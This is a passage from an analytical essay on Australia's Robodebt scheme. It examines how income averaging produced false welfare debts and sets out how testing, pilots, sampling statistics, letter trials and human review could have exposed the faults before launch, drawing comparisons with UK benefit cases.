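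Movement on and off benefits probably did more damage. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of 2015–16, and during the year around 500,000 joined and 325,000 left. Anyone who joined after losing a job or left after finding one might have had the same pattern of income as the woman in the first example.

DHS could have learned all of this without a royal commission. Official statistics from 2014 showed that about 53 per cent of casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next, a share that had been broadly stable since 2008. Governments had also amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work, yet the scheme assumed that their earnings were steady. When Whiteford first wrote about averaging in 2017, he thought Centrelink couldn't possibly have used it.

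In staff instructions that Glenn quotes, DHS also warned that averaging income over 12 months would give the wrong result for someone who had worked for part of the year and should have received the full rate at other times, and that it might do so if income had varied greatly. It told staff to find out the periods actually worked. But when Glenn asked whether it had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low, DHS said it had not.

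### Testing on past cases

DHS probably had most of what it needed to test averaging well. Its files from earlier manual investigations often held fortnightly pay records from employers and the debt that staff had calculated from them. Since 2010–11 it had also stored the matched tax data from the ATO. A tester could have taken several thousand finished cases, run averaging on the tax data alone, and compared each result with the staff's figure.

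The tester must exclude any old file in which staff averaged the income themselves, because otherwise the test would partly compare averaging with itself. The old files were also the mismatches most likely to be real debts, so testing only on them would probably make averaging look more accurate than it was. The tester therefore also needs a random sample of the unexamined mismatches, and must obtain pay records for them.

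The results should be reported case by case, because a total can hide almost anything. Put the woman with the false debt of $5,233.80 in a group with six people whose debts averaging understates by $865.80 each, as in the second example. The errors nearly cancel, leaving a difference of $39, or less than $6 a person. Yet all seven results are wrong, and one person has a bill for thousands of dollars that she does not owe. More useful measures would be:

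- the share of people with a calculated debt who really owed nothing;
- the share whose debt was too high, and by how much;
- the share whose debt was too low, and by how much;
- each of these separately for students, casual workers, people on benefit for part of the year, and people whose employer gave the full financial year as the period of employment.

The tester should also separate averaged cases from those in which the person supplied fortnightly figures. Glenn was satisfied that the OCI could calculate a debt accurately if someone entered their income properly. That may well be right, but it applies only to calculations that did not use averaging, and most people who went through the OCI got averaged debts. Glenn did suggest that DHS test a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had not answered the first letter.

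Even a small test might have been enough to reveal the problem. Glenn's report describes six people with debts of more than $1,000 that staff later recalculated. The total fell from $20,597 to $1,717, and two people owed nothing. People who complain to an ombudsman are more likely than others to have a wrong debt, so we can't estimate the scheme's error rate from these cases. But their circumstances were ordinary. One was a casual security guard who said he had claimed benefit only when he had no shifts, and his debt went from $3,777.43 to zero. A check of a few dozen files in early 2015 would very likely have found people like him.

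### Testing on invented cases

Testers can use past cases to measure how often a calculation fails, but invented cases are better for finding out why, and testers can write them before any data arrive. Each invented case needs a fortnight-by-fortnight history and a correct answer that someone has worked out by hand from the legislation, without looking at the software.

The table uses the July 2016 Newstart rules for a single person without children. Unless otherwise stated, the person is on benefit all year. All amounts exclude penalties.

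| Invented case | Correct debt | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earns $400 every fortnight and declares it | $0 | $0 |
| Earns $400 every fortnight and declares nothing | $4,227.60 | $4,227.60 |
| Earns $200 every fortnight and declares nothing | $1,248.00 | $1,248.00 |
| Earns $0 and $400 by turns and declares nothing | $2,113.80 | $1,248.00 |
| Earns $1,600 in 13 fortnights off benefit, then nothing in 13 on benefit; employer gives exact dates | $0 | $0 |
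| The same, but employer gives the whole year | $0 | $5,233.80 |
| Earns $400 every fortnight and declares it under another name for the employer | $0 | $6,240.00 if the software counts the job twice |

The third and fourth rows are the most damaging. Both people earned $5,200 in the year, so averaging must give them the same debt, and no change to the formula could fix this. If a tester can construct such a pair, the system needs better data or must leave those cases to staff.

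The last row reflects the OCI's real trouble with employers' names. Glenn's example is someone who had declared income from "Maccas" instead of McDonald's.

A full set would contain many more cases. Some should test incomes exactly at the thresholds of $104, $254 and $1,023, and a dollar either side of each. Others should cover two jobs at once, holiday pay paid as a lump sum, a person who starts or stops receiving benefit partway through a fortnight, and Working Credit, where the order in which someone earns money affects the result.

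The tests should include several cases in which a payslip overlaps two benefit fortnights, because income apportionment later caused trouble. Services Australia has since told its staff to assign income to a single benefit fortnight if the pay period falls entirely within it, and not to apportion income when a pay period overlaps several fortnights. The correct answer may therefore depend on which version of the law applied at the time, so each test case should have a date.

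The tester should also check whether the software offsets underpayments against overpayments. The National Anti-Corruption Commission describes a process that identified fortnights in which averaged income was higher than declared income, but does not mention any allowance for fortnights in which it was lower. Suppose a person truthfully declares $300 and $500 in alternate fortnights, and some other discrepancy triggers a review. The average is $400, so the software would calculate a $60 overpayment for each $300 fortnight and a $60 underpayment for each $500 fortnight. If it counted only the overpayments, it would raise a false debt of $780 over the year, even though the total reduction in benefit calculated from the average would be exactly right.

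### Two paydays in one month under Universal Credit

A British case shows that a calculation can get the timing of income wrong without any averaging. Universal Credit, the United Kingdom's main working-age benefit, uses monthly assessment periods whose dates depend on when the person first claimed. The rules counted wages in the period when the claimant received them.

Suppose a woman's assessment period starts on the last day of each month, and her employer pays her on the last working day. When the last day of the month is a Sunday, her wages arrive on the Friday, just before the new period begins. The old period then contains two months' wages and the new one may contain none. Her benefit falls sharply and then jumps, even though her job and salary haven't changed.

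She can also lose money overall. Some claimants had a work allowance, an amount they could earn each month before their benefit fell by 63 pence for each further pound. If her allowance is £200 and she earns £1,000 a month, her benefit normally falls by £504 a month, or £1,008 over two months. If both wages fall in one period, she can use only one allowance, so her benefit falls by 63 per cent of £1,800, or £1,134. The early payday costs her £126, provided her benefit was large enough to absorb the whole reduction.

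Four single mothers challenged this treatment. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the minister had acted irrationally by not making an exception for people in their position. The government then changed the regulations so that officials could move one of the two payments into a different assessment period.

The remedy was almost the reverse of the one Robodebt needed. DHS had spread out income that the law required it to assign to particular fortnights, whereas British officials had assigned each wage strictly by its date when moving one would have been fairer. The British software applied the regulations as the government had written them, so a tester who took the correct answers from the regulations would have passed it. To find the problem, the tester would have needed to run an ordinary monthly salary through a few years of real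 calendar dates, including weekends and bank holidays, and ask policy staff to explain every month in which the benefit changed but the salary did not.

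## Running a pilot that can show the system is not ready

A calculation can pass tests on old files and still fail in use, when the data is current, staff are busy and some people have moved house. A pilot, a limited run before full launch, is the usual way to check for this. It is worth running only if a bad enough result would stop the launch, and DHS doesn't seem to have set up its own trials that way. It ran three between early 2015 and September 2016 and expanded the scheme after each one.

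### The trials before September 2016

DHS started with a desk study in 2014, in which averaged debts came out 13 per cent higher than manually calculated ones, according to *Robodebt* (Brogan, 2023). Brogan's source is a newspaper article by Tom Burton in the Australian Financial Review, not the royal commission's report, so the figure deserves little weight. If it is right, DHS had evidence before the scheme began that averaging overcharged people, and because 13 per cent is a net figure, the errors in individual cases would have been larger. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, had reservations that same year because nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups.

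The first trial on real people was a two-stage pilot in 2015. Sources disagree about whether it came before or after the government approved the scheme. Glenn wrote that DHS ran the pilot before asking for approval. According to a published summary of the royal commission's report, the pilot started in April 2015, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission also places it after the Cabinet committee's approval on 25 March. The later date is more likely, since both commissions had far more documents than Glenn did. If so, ministers had accepted the projected savings before DHS had any results from the pilot.

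*Robodebt rolled out despite pilot problems*, in The Canberra Times, describes a departmental brief on 1,000 people who were probably one stage of the 2,600-person pilot. Of these, 58 per cent did not respond to their letter. Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch, wrote in May 2015 that officials took the people who did not respond to be "satisfied with the information in the letter". He later accepted at the royal commission that there could be other reasons, including that the letter never arrived. Holmes put to him the cynical view that DHS went ahead because the pilot had shown that most people wouldn't answer, which would let it raise the debt. Ryman replied that DHS had wanted people to engage.

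Whatever the motive, DHS learned how many people replied but not how many debts were correct. Someone who replied might send payslips. For someone who didn't, staff relied on the ATO figure, which left nothing to compare the debt with. Suppose that 20 per cent of the 420 people who replied, or 84 people, turned out to owe nothing. (Glenn gives roughly this share for cases that ended without a debt after contact with the customer, both in the OCI and under the old manual process.) Anywhere from none to all of the other 580 might also have owed nothing, so the share for the whole group could be anywhere from 8.4 to 66.4 per cent. That range is too wide to support a decision to launch.

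The manual programme that began in July 2015 was in effect a much larger trial, with about 100,000 mismatches, nearly 40 times the number of people in the pilot. DHS may still have been piloting when it began, since an exhibit list from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme includes a "PAYG Pilot Register Phase 3" apparently dated 24 August 2015. Randomly checking a few hundred of the 100,000 mismatches would have given DHS a good estimate of the programme's error rate a year before the website opened. But the royal commission found that neither the pilot nor the manual programme was properly evaluated before the full launch, according to its overview in Tasmanian Times.

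DHS had planned to launch the online system in full on 1 July 2016. It delayed this until September and began with a limited release of about 1,000 cases. This was the most sensible step in the sequence, because staff can correct 1,000 cases by hand. DHS then went straight to 20,000 letters a week, twenty times the size of the trial. The royal commission found that several problems were still unresolved, including incorrect treatment of particular allowances and payments.

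DHS estimated that it would carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17. At 20,000 a week, that would take 39 weeks, almost exactly the time from late September to the end of the financial year in June. The pace seems to have been set by the annual target, with little regard to the results of the limited release. Scott Britton, a former national manager at DHS, told the royal commission that staff knew of problems with the technology but "it wasn't really an option at the time to not deliver". Under that pressure, no result from the 1,000 cases in the limited release could have had much effect on the rollout.

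### How the savings estimate went wrong

The February 2015 brief to ministers put the gross savings from income matching at about $1.2 billion. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later put them at $1.1 billion, still for 866,857 reviews. That is about $1,270 per review. One can break down any estimate of this kind as follows:

*gross savings = number of reviews × share that find an overpayment × average overpayment × share recovered*

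If 80 per cent of reviews had found an overpayment and everyone had repaid in full, the average debt would have had to be about $1,590, before deducting running costs.

Only the number of reviews could simply be counted. A forecast can be far too high if it treats the unexamined mismatches like the riskier ones that staff had already picked out. Glenn puts the total number of mismatches at roughly 300,000 a year. As an invented example, suppose the 20,000 that staff examined were worth $2,000 each on average and the other 280,000 were worth $200. An official who applied the $2,000 average to the unexamined files would forecast $560 million a year from them, ten times the true $56 million. Correcting this mistake requires a sample of the files that staff had left alone, because studying more of the old investigations would not show what those files were worth.

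The pilot should also have led DHS to lower its savings forecast. Failing to reply didn't prove that someone owed a debt, so DHS could properly count savings only from people who replied, unless its staff obtained pay records for the rest. At an expected saving of $1,270 per review, a reply rate of 42 per cent would have supported about $460 million of the $1.1 billion forecast. To pursue the remainder lawfully, DHS would have needed many more staff for work that the scheme was supposed to do without them.

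According to Brogan, the royal commission put the scheme's net cost to the Commonwealth at $565 million, and that was before the second settlement.

Two recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme deal with such estimates. Under Recommendation 15.5, Services Australia and DSS should document the basis for the assumptions and inputs in any compliance budget measure, including where the data came from. Under Recommendation 15.6, they should give this documentation to the Department of Finance when seeking its agreement to the costings, so that Finance can investigate and test the assumptions. A Finance official with such a document in 2015 could have asked who had measured the share of mismatches that were overpayments, and on which files.

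But neither recommendation requires a pilot, so an agency could satisfy both with a carefully documented guess. It would be better for the agency to mark each number in the estimate as measured or assumed, and to hold back the main funding until a pilot has replaced the important assumptions with measurements.

### Designing a pilot that could fail

Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023), in *Robodebt*, a case study of the scheme as an IT project, argue that an organisation should not act on opaque inferences about people without first testing carefully how well they fit reality. For Robodebt, a pilot that did this might have gone as follows:

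1. Draw cases at random from all the mismatches the system will handle. Staff must not leave out people with old addresses, several jobs or missing records.
2. Run the software on these cases exactly as it would run after launch, but send no letters and raise no debts.
3. Obtain ground truth for every case by getting fortnightly pay records. An officer who has not seen the software's answer then works out the correct debt from them.
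4. Before anyone compares the two answers, write down the error limits and name the official who must refuse the launch if the system exceeds them.
5. Count a case with no usable pay records as an error, or at least report the result both with and without such cases.
6. If the system fails, fix it and test it again on a new random sample.

Recipients lose no money to the system while its output is withheld. If an officer finds from payslips that someone was overpaid, the agency can raise that debt in the ordinary way, with proper evidence. The pilot still intrudes on people's privacy, because asking an employer for old pay records may reveal that a former worker claimed benefits. The royal commission noted that some recipients found this embarrassing. Bank statements could replace some of these requests, but only when the agency can find the person and get their consent.

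Step 5 prevents a system from passing because staff dropped the difficult cases. Cases with missing pay records are likely to involve defunct employers and short, irregular jobs, for which averaging is especially unreliable. If staff drop 40 such cases out of 400 and find 18 errors in the remaining 360, they will report an error rate of 5 per cent. The true rate could be as high as 14.5 per cent, because all 40 dropped cases could also be errors.

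The limits in step 4 depend on how much harm an error does. For a system that sends people bills for thousands of dollars, one might require that no more than 1 per cent of the debts fall on people who owe nothing, and that no more than 5 per cent are too high by more than $50, Robodebt's own threshold for raising a debt. Reasonable people could choose other numbers, but choosing them before seeing the results matters more, since officials who have already seen a 7 per cent error rate will be tempted to decide that 8 per cent is acceptable.

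Investigating 400 cases would have taken the staff roughly a week at the old rate of about 20,000 a year.

### How many cases to check

In *The Robodebt Tragedy* (2023), the statisticians Trewin, Fisher and Cressie blame the disaster on a lack of statistical thinking. The statistics a pilot needs are fairly simple.

Suppose a fraction *p* of the debts the software raises are wrong. The chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen debts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent and *n* is 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. So if a tester checks 300 debts and finds no errors, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*. To bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent, the tester needs about 3,000 debts without an error.

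A clean result on 300 cases is therefore only limited reassurance. If all 866,857 reviews had led to debts, an error rate of 1 per cent would have meant more than 8,600 people billed for money they did not owe. But a much smaller sample is enough to expose a badly flawed system. If one debt in five is false, the chance of finding no false debts in 14 random cases is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4 per cent.

A tester who finds errors wants to know how common they are. The margin of error for a rate *p* measured in *n* cases is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). With 80 errors in 400 cases, the rate is 20 per cent and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400), or 3.9 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 16 and 24 per cent. Checking four times as many cases would only halve the margin.

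The size of the whole scheme hardly affects these calculations. A random sample of 400 cases measures the error rate among 866,857 mismatches about as precisely as among 50,000. But the margin of error must be calculated separately for each group the tester wants to report on. If students make up a tenth of the 400, the sample includes only 40 of them, and the margin around a 20 per cent error rate grows to about 12 points. An agency that needs a reliable figure for students should sample 400 students.

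A rule that allows no errors in 300 cases often rejects good systems. A system that makes a mistake in only 1 case in 500 would fail nearly half the time. With 1,000 cases, the tester can allow up to four errors and still have about a 97 per cent chance of rejecting a system whose true error rate is 1 per cent. The system that errs in 1 case in 500 would now pass about 95 per cent of the time. The extra 700 cases may well be worth checking, because officials will resent a test that keeps failing systems that work, and may stop using it.

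Repeating the test also raises the chance that a system passes by luck. A system with a true error rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the 300-case test. If the agency runs ten such tests on an unchanged system, the chance that it passes at least one is about 40 per cent. The agency should therefore record every attempt and say what it changed between attempts.

### The check that HMRC dropped

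Even a good pilot can mislead if the agency then launches a different system from the one it tested. In 2025 the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), used travel records to look for families who had moved abroad but were still receiving child benefit, which normally stops after eight weeks away. The government said a pilot had stopped about 2,600 wrongful claims and saved £17 million, and it expected the full scheme to save £350 million over five years.

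In the pilot, HMRC had also checked its payroll tax records for signs that a parent was still working in the UK. It dropped this check to streamline the process when it expanded the scheme, and suspended payments to about 23,500 families. Thousands of them had never emigrated. Some had flown out of Belfast on holiday and come home through Dublin. The UK does not routinely record people crossing the Irish land border, so they appeared to have left for good. After press reports that autumn, HMRC apologised, restored the payroll check and began giving families a month to respond before suspending their payments.

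The pilot had tested travel records and payroll records together, so its results were weak evidence of how travel records would work alone. DHS had made a similar change in 2015, when it kept the old data matching but mostly stopped asking employers for pay details. An agency should treat a system with any check removed as a new system that needs a new pilot, even if the software has barely changed.

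The figures the government announced were also weak because they counted claims stopped and money saved, so an eligible family that misses a letter and loses its benefit adds to both totals. The payroll check reduces such mistakes but does not help a parent who is self-employed or caring for children full-time. To learn how often the scheme was wrong, HMRC needed to take a random sample of the families it had flagged, including those that had not replied, and establish where each was living.

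### Would a government agree to this?

Carney identifies efficiency and restraint on spending as a key driver of automation in government, and argues that preventive measures before launch are problematic for mass decisions in human services. He also thinks recent reforms do little about the more powerful structural causes of harm. For pilots, this suggests that a government that wants the savings has little reason to run an open test that might show they don't exist. Robodebt supports this. Britton recalled that the emphasis within DHS was on "the dollars and the savings", and once the May 2015 budget had counted the $1.7 billion, abandoning the scheme would have meant finding the money elsewhere.

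The best time to run the pilot is before the savings go into the budget. At that stage no minister has announced a figure, and testing the system on several hundred closed files takes a few weeks and needs no new powers or publicity. The Department of Finance also has its own reason to want the result, because it has to deal with the shortfall if the savings never arrive. It could refuse to count the savings from an automated compliance measure until the agency supplies measured error rates along with the assumptions that Recommendation 15.6 already covers. The agency could then publish the results when the government announces the measure, so that outsiders could check whether the system it launches is the one it tested.

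This only partly answers Carney. Finance works for the same government, and a Cabinet determined to announce a saving can overrule it. Officials might also leave a bad result out of the Cabinet proposal, as they did with the 2014 legal objection. But they would know that the files contained a measured rate of false debts, which is much harder to explain away later than the absence of a test.

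## Testing the letters, the website and what happens when people do not reply

The pilot described above sends no letters, so it can measure errors in the calculation but not whether people could correct them. DHS relied on recipients to correct such errors. An agency that does the same needs a second trial in which real people receive the letters and try to use the website.

### From the first letter to the debt

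In late 2016, someone like the woman in the earlier example gets a letter about a job she left in 2012. She declared everything truthfully and owed nothing, but her employer had reported a full year's employment. The letter says she needs to respond, although DHS did not send it under any of its legal powers to demand information. She has 21 days. DHS later allowed 28, according to The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system*, after the Ombudsman found that 21 days was not always fair.

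The letter gave no phone number for the compliance staff. Officials had left it out to make people reply online, after taking advice on "behavioural insights", the use of psychology to influence what people do. The Conversation reported that they took such advice even on the colour of the letters. If recipients found a number elsewhere and called, staff had instructions to send them back to the website. So many people still needed help that DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff.

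The website showed her the employer's name, her total pay and the dates of the job, and asked her to confirm or correct them. Nobody had tested these screens with users. DHS planned to test them in 2017, after the full launch, according to the royal commission's overview in Tasmanian Times. People had trouble uploading documents, the site sometimes went down, and DHS's own compliance officers struggled with the system.

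To correct the figures, she needed payslips from 2012, but DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help, and some recipients had left their jobs on bad terms. The New Daily (2023) reported that one recipient, Mr Thompson, told the royal commission that finding his payslips took a lot of time and that "dealing with Centrelink is a full-time job". Another recipient sent in 71 pages of bank statements. The Ulladulla Times reported that she kept getting demands at an old address that she had asked Centrelink to change.

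If the woman never replied, she got a debt notice based on averaging. She might have moved or stopped checking myGov, the online account people use to deal with government agencies. Karen Harfield, who ran customer compliance at DHS, told the royal commission that the process was the same for recipients "whether they received the letter or not", according to The New Daily (2022). The notice didn't explain the calculation, so she couldn't see that the mistake was in the dates of her job.

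DHS could also add the 10 per cent penalty, or $523.38 on the $5,233.80 debt in the earlier example. To charge it lawfully, DHS needed strong evidence that she had failed to report a change in her income, but it had only the averaged figure. People with a reasonable excuse were exempt, but the reminder letters and debt notices did not mention this, according to passages of Glenn's report reproduced by North Coast Voices (2017), a blog. After Glenn's office raised concerns, DHS stopped adding the penalty automatically for people it had not managed to contact, and began sending first letters by registered post.

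### What a missing reply shows

DHS treated silence as agreement with the tax office's figure. Silence would be good evidence of a debt only if people who owed money were much more likely to stay silent than people who didn't.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 mismatches are real overpayments. If 60 per cent of people stay silent whether or not they owe anything, half of the silent people owe money, and DHS has learned nothing from their silence. If the rates are 65 per cent for people who owe money and 55 per cent for people who don't, 325 of the 600 silent people owe money, so the chance that a silent person owes money rises from 50 per cent to 54. That increase might justify looking at the file but not sending a bill, and it doesn't show how much the person owes.

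The share of people who don't reply therefore belongs in the test results next to the error rate, because in a system like Robodebt it largely determines how many debts are based on a guess. In the 2015 pilot, far more people failed to reply than the budget forecast had assumed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary. The royal commission called the pilot's results alarming. If the full scheme produced the same results, 60 per cent of its reviews would end in averaged debts that were probably wrong.

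Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, but a November 2015 email records that it was "not progressing to the Secretary". The royal commission thought either Campbell had heard the results and preferred not to have them in writing, or staff were afraid to give her bad news. An agency can guard against both by requiring the document that authorises the launch to include the non-response rate.

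From February to August 2017, DHS suspended averaging for people who had received a letter but had not started or finished their review, and then resumed it.

The later versions of the scheme suggest that letters, websites and phone help have a large effect on the number of debts. DHS said that about 80 per cent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt once the review was finished. Under the EIC, about 52 per cent of people who got a letter ended up with a debt. Averaging also became less common. 76 per cent of people who went through the OCI had averaged debts, so nearly all OCI debts must have relied on averaging, compared with 52 to 66 per cent of debts in each year from 2017–18. Better communication very likely explains some of these differences, but DHS may also have picked different cases, and some of the later reviews may never have finished.

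### Debt collection

If a current recipient did not agree to a repayment plan within 28 days of the debt notice, DHS automatically began withholding part of their benefit, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. It could take former recipients' tax refunds, wages or savings by sending an order to whoever held the money, and software issued the vast majority of these orders. DHS could also stop some debtors from leaving the country. Parliament removed the six-year limit on recovering social security debts in late 2016.

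DHS passed many debts to private collectors and paid them a commission on what they recovered. Collectors who had recovered part of a debt got extra time to pursue the rest. DHS also required them to warn people about the severe measures it could take. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how some recipients borrowed money or drew on their retirement savings early to pay. By this stage, someone who had never seen the first letter could be paying off a debt that no official had checked.

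### Harm to recipients

People told the royal commission that they felt vilified and worn down, and some said a debt demand had led them to consider suicide. Two mothers gave evidence about sons who died by suicide after DHS pursued them. The commission also examined a third death, which appeared to have resulted from a mismatch letter sent in 2017, and was confident there had been other such deaths. Services Australia had no figures, and the commission accepted it was hard to see how anyone could collect them reliably.

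One of the men was Rhys Cauzzo. In the weeks before his mother found him dead, debt collectors had sent him six letters, called him 13 times and texted him, according to The New Daily (2023). DHS had known since September 2015 that he suffered from anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. His file should have carried a warning, but the department missed this when it investigated after his death. The royal commission found that the department had checked only superficially whether staff followed procedure.

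By July 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families had named the scheme as a factor. He did not order a full review. Before the launch, DHS was preparing to send unexpected demands for thousands of dollars to a large group that included many people who were ill, homeless or fleeing violence. It could have foreseen that some of them would be in danger and planned for it, even though suicide usually has several causes and a test before launch can't predict an individual death.

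### People whom DHS meant to protect

Centrelink could put a vulnerability indicator on a person's file, and DHS used these indicators to exclude some people from the scheme or give them help from staff. The royal commission called this a hopelessly inadequate protection. DHS had decided that the indicators for released prisoners and for people with significant caring responsibilities were not relevant to income reviews. For at least part of the scheme, DHS offered help from staff only to people with a current indicator. Indicators often lapsed, according to Schneider, and staff applied them inconsistently. A person with a lasting illness could therefore lose the protection when their indicator lapsed.

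Some exclusions in the policy were probably also missing from the software. Recommendation 11.1 of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme is that Services Australia should document whom it intends to exclude from a compliance process and, unless there is a technical obstacle, put the exclusion mechanism into the technical specification that programmers build from. This implies that DHS had not reliably done so. If an exclusion appears only in a policy paper, the software will still send letters to the people who were meant to be excluded.

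### Warnings from staff and advocates

Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer, became concerned in 2015 that the new process could not find all the information needed to investigate a mismatch. In early 2016 she told her supervisor, a help desk and then her directors. In January 2017 she wrote to Campbell. The royal commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns.

That same month another Centrelink worker described the system's faults to a journalist, including double-counted income, penalties where none should apply, and a rule against checking the system's results against evidence that people had already supplied. Within 15 minutes of hearing about the worker, Tudge dictated a response, which did not address wrong debts. DHS publicly called the claims incorrect, but it was introducing a manual check at the time, which the royal commission took as tacit confirmation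 that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

DHS had not consulted any outside welfare groups on the design. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister about wrong averages, penalties for people who might never have heard from DHS, the difficulty of finding old records, website faults, poor help from staff, and debt collection that began without warning. An experienced welfare adviser who spent an afternoon with the draft letter and screens in 2015 would have noticed most of these problems. Glenn thought that better planning, system testing and risk management could have reduced many of the problems, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017).

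### Administrative burden

Researchers use the term "administrative burden" for the time and knowledge a process requires of people and the strain it puts on them. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan's book *Administrative Burden* (2018) divides it into the burden of learning what to do, the burden of doing it, and the psychological burden. Robodebt imposed all three, because recipients had to work out what an unclear letter required, find and upload old payslips, and live with an official suggestion that they had cheated. Carney includes administrative burden among the ideas relevant to the risks of automated decisions in human services.

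An experiment published in 2015 gives another reason not to read silence as agreement. The economists Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli worked with the US tax agency to write to about 35,000 people who had not claimed tax credits worth US$26 million in total, despite an earlier notice. Another letter prompted many of them to claim, and a simpler letter prompted more. These people stood to gain money by replying, so they can't all have considered the first offer and declined it.

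The research also suggests that burdens weigh most on people who are ill, poor or short of time. An average completion rate can therefore hide a group in which hardly anyone completes the process, so the agency should report results by group.

Some burden on recipients is unavoidable when a benefit depends on fortnightly income. But DHS counted the staff time it saved without counting the time recipients spent. If each of the 866,857 planned reviews had taken a recipient five hours, the total would have been 4.3 million hours, or the work of about 2,500 people full-time for a year.

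### A test plan

The royal commission's recommendations cover most of what a trial should include, but they do not specify which results should stop a launch. The table suggests some, and includes a test of debt collection based on Recommendation 18.1, under which Services Australia should generally not pursue a debt while the person is disputing it.

| Test | Result that should stop the launch | Recommendation |
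|---|---|---|
| Watch recipients read the letter and use the website, then ask what they think they have agreed to | Many think they have confirmed a yearly total, but the software will spread it over fortnights | 10.1, 23.3 |
| Send trial letters and find out how many reached the right person | The agency can't separate people who ignored the letter from people who never got it | 10.1 |
| Have people without internet access, without a fixed address or in remote areas try to reply by phone or in person | Any of these groups has no workable way to reply | 10.1, 11.4 |
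| Run an invented file for each group that the agency means to exclude | The software produces a letter | 11.1 |
| Run files for people who have trouble responding, including some with old vulnerability indicators | The file can't record the problem, or an indicator expires without anyone contacting the person | 11.2, 11.3 |
| Ask advocates which groups will struggle, and record how staff will deal with each | A group has no arrangement | 11.4, 12.3 |
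| Have frontline staff work through trial cases and report faults | Managers leave a serious fault unanswered | 13.1, 13.2 |
| Dispute a trial debt | Collection continues | 18.1 |

Services Australia has a procedure for mail that comes back marked "return to sender", but a new tenant may throw a letter away instead of returning it. In a trial, staff should phone, text or, if necessary, visit everyone who does not reply. Suppose they write to 500 people and 200 reply, a rate of 40 per cent. If follow-up shows that 150 letters never reached the right person, the reply rate among people who got the letter was 57 per cent. Bad addresses would then explain half of the non-replies, and better wording would not fix those.

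As in the earlier pilot, the software must raise no debts, and staff should get pay records for everyone. The agency can then calculate what share of the people who owed nothing managed to show it. This share may be low even if most people who reach each step complete it. If 80 per cent of the people who owe nothing get the letter, 70 per cent of those understand it, 60 per cent of those can find their records and 80 per cent of those succeed in sending them, only 27 per cent manage to show it. Under Robodebt's rules, most of the other 73 per cent could have ended up with a false debt.

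Recommendation 23.3 calls for "specific testing" to keep recipients at the forefront, but an agency could claim to have met it by holding a single workshop. Schneider wrote after the royal commission reported in 2023 that debt letters still gave little information about why or how a person had come to owe money, although Recommendation 10.1 calls for clear explanations in plain language. A numerical threshold would be harder to evade. For instance, the agency could refuse to launch the system until at least 95 per cent of the people in the trial who owe nothing end up with no debt. A system that raises debts against people because they did not reply would probably fail that test, so the agency would have to send unanswered cases to staff who can obtain the pay records themselves.

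## Deciding what staff must review

Sending unanswered cases to staff helps only if staff can find out what the person earned and act on it. For human review to be useful, an official must examine the case and have the information, time and power to change the result. DHS had people working on Robodebt throughout, but for a large share of the debts, nobody seems to have reviewed the case in this way.

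### What compliance officers did before the software

Under the old manual process, an officer stayed involved in a case to the end, according to *Handling of personal information*, a report by Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC. Glenn describes how the officer could demand payslips from the recipient by legal notice before turning to the employer. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* says officers asked employers for income by date so they could check when the recipient had earned it. The officer then typed each fortnight's earnings into a program that calculated the debt.

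This would very likely have cleared the woman in the earlier example, because her employer's payroll records would have shown her job ended before she claimed. DHS dismantled the process in two steps. In the manual phase of 2015–16, it kept the officers but mostly stopped them from collecting evidence. In the OCI, it also removed the officers from most cases.

| Task | Before July 2015 | Manual phase | OCI | EIC and CUPI |
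|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hear the recipient's explanation | Officer | Officer, if the person called | Website | Website or officer |
| Get pay records from employers | Officer, if needed | Nobody | Nobody | Officer, rarely |
| Handle a case with no reply | Officer, using employer's records | Officer, by averaging | Software, by averaging | Officer phones twice, then averaging |

Under the OCI, a case typically reached an officer when the recipient had sent evidence that the software did not accept. The officer either fixed the problem and returned the case to the software or assessed it by hand. Recipients who never replied sent no evidence to trigger this check, so the software alone decided the cases with the least evidence.

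The royal commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in this phase (quoted in Murray, Cheong and Paterson, *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). DHS therefore issued debts based on wrong or misapplied data without anyone reviewing them.

Even asking for a review did not guarantee that a person would look at the debt. Ms D, a recipient in Glenn's report, disputed a debt of $2,203.24 online on 3 November 2016. She said DHS texted her at two o'clock the next morning to say it had reviewed the debt and upheld it. It seems unlikely that an officer had read her file overnight. When a specialist recalculated the debt from her payslips later that month, it fell to $332.21.

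### What staff could see and change after 2017

Putting a human back into an automated process is not enough to make it safe. The royal commission wrote that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, but DHS kept averaging income even after it had more or less put staff back in.

From February 2017, a case went to an officer if the recipient disputed any part of the assessment, had no payslips or bank statements, or had certain complications such as compensation payments. DHS took on 500 temporary staff that September and another 1,000 in early 2018, according to Ombudsman Manthorpe's April 2019 follow-up report. DHS also stopped raising debts against people who had not replied unless it had proof that the letter had arrived and an officer had tried to phone them at least twice.

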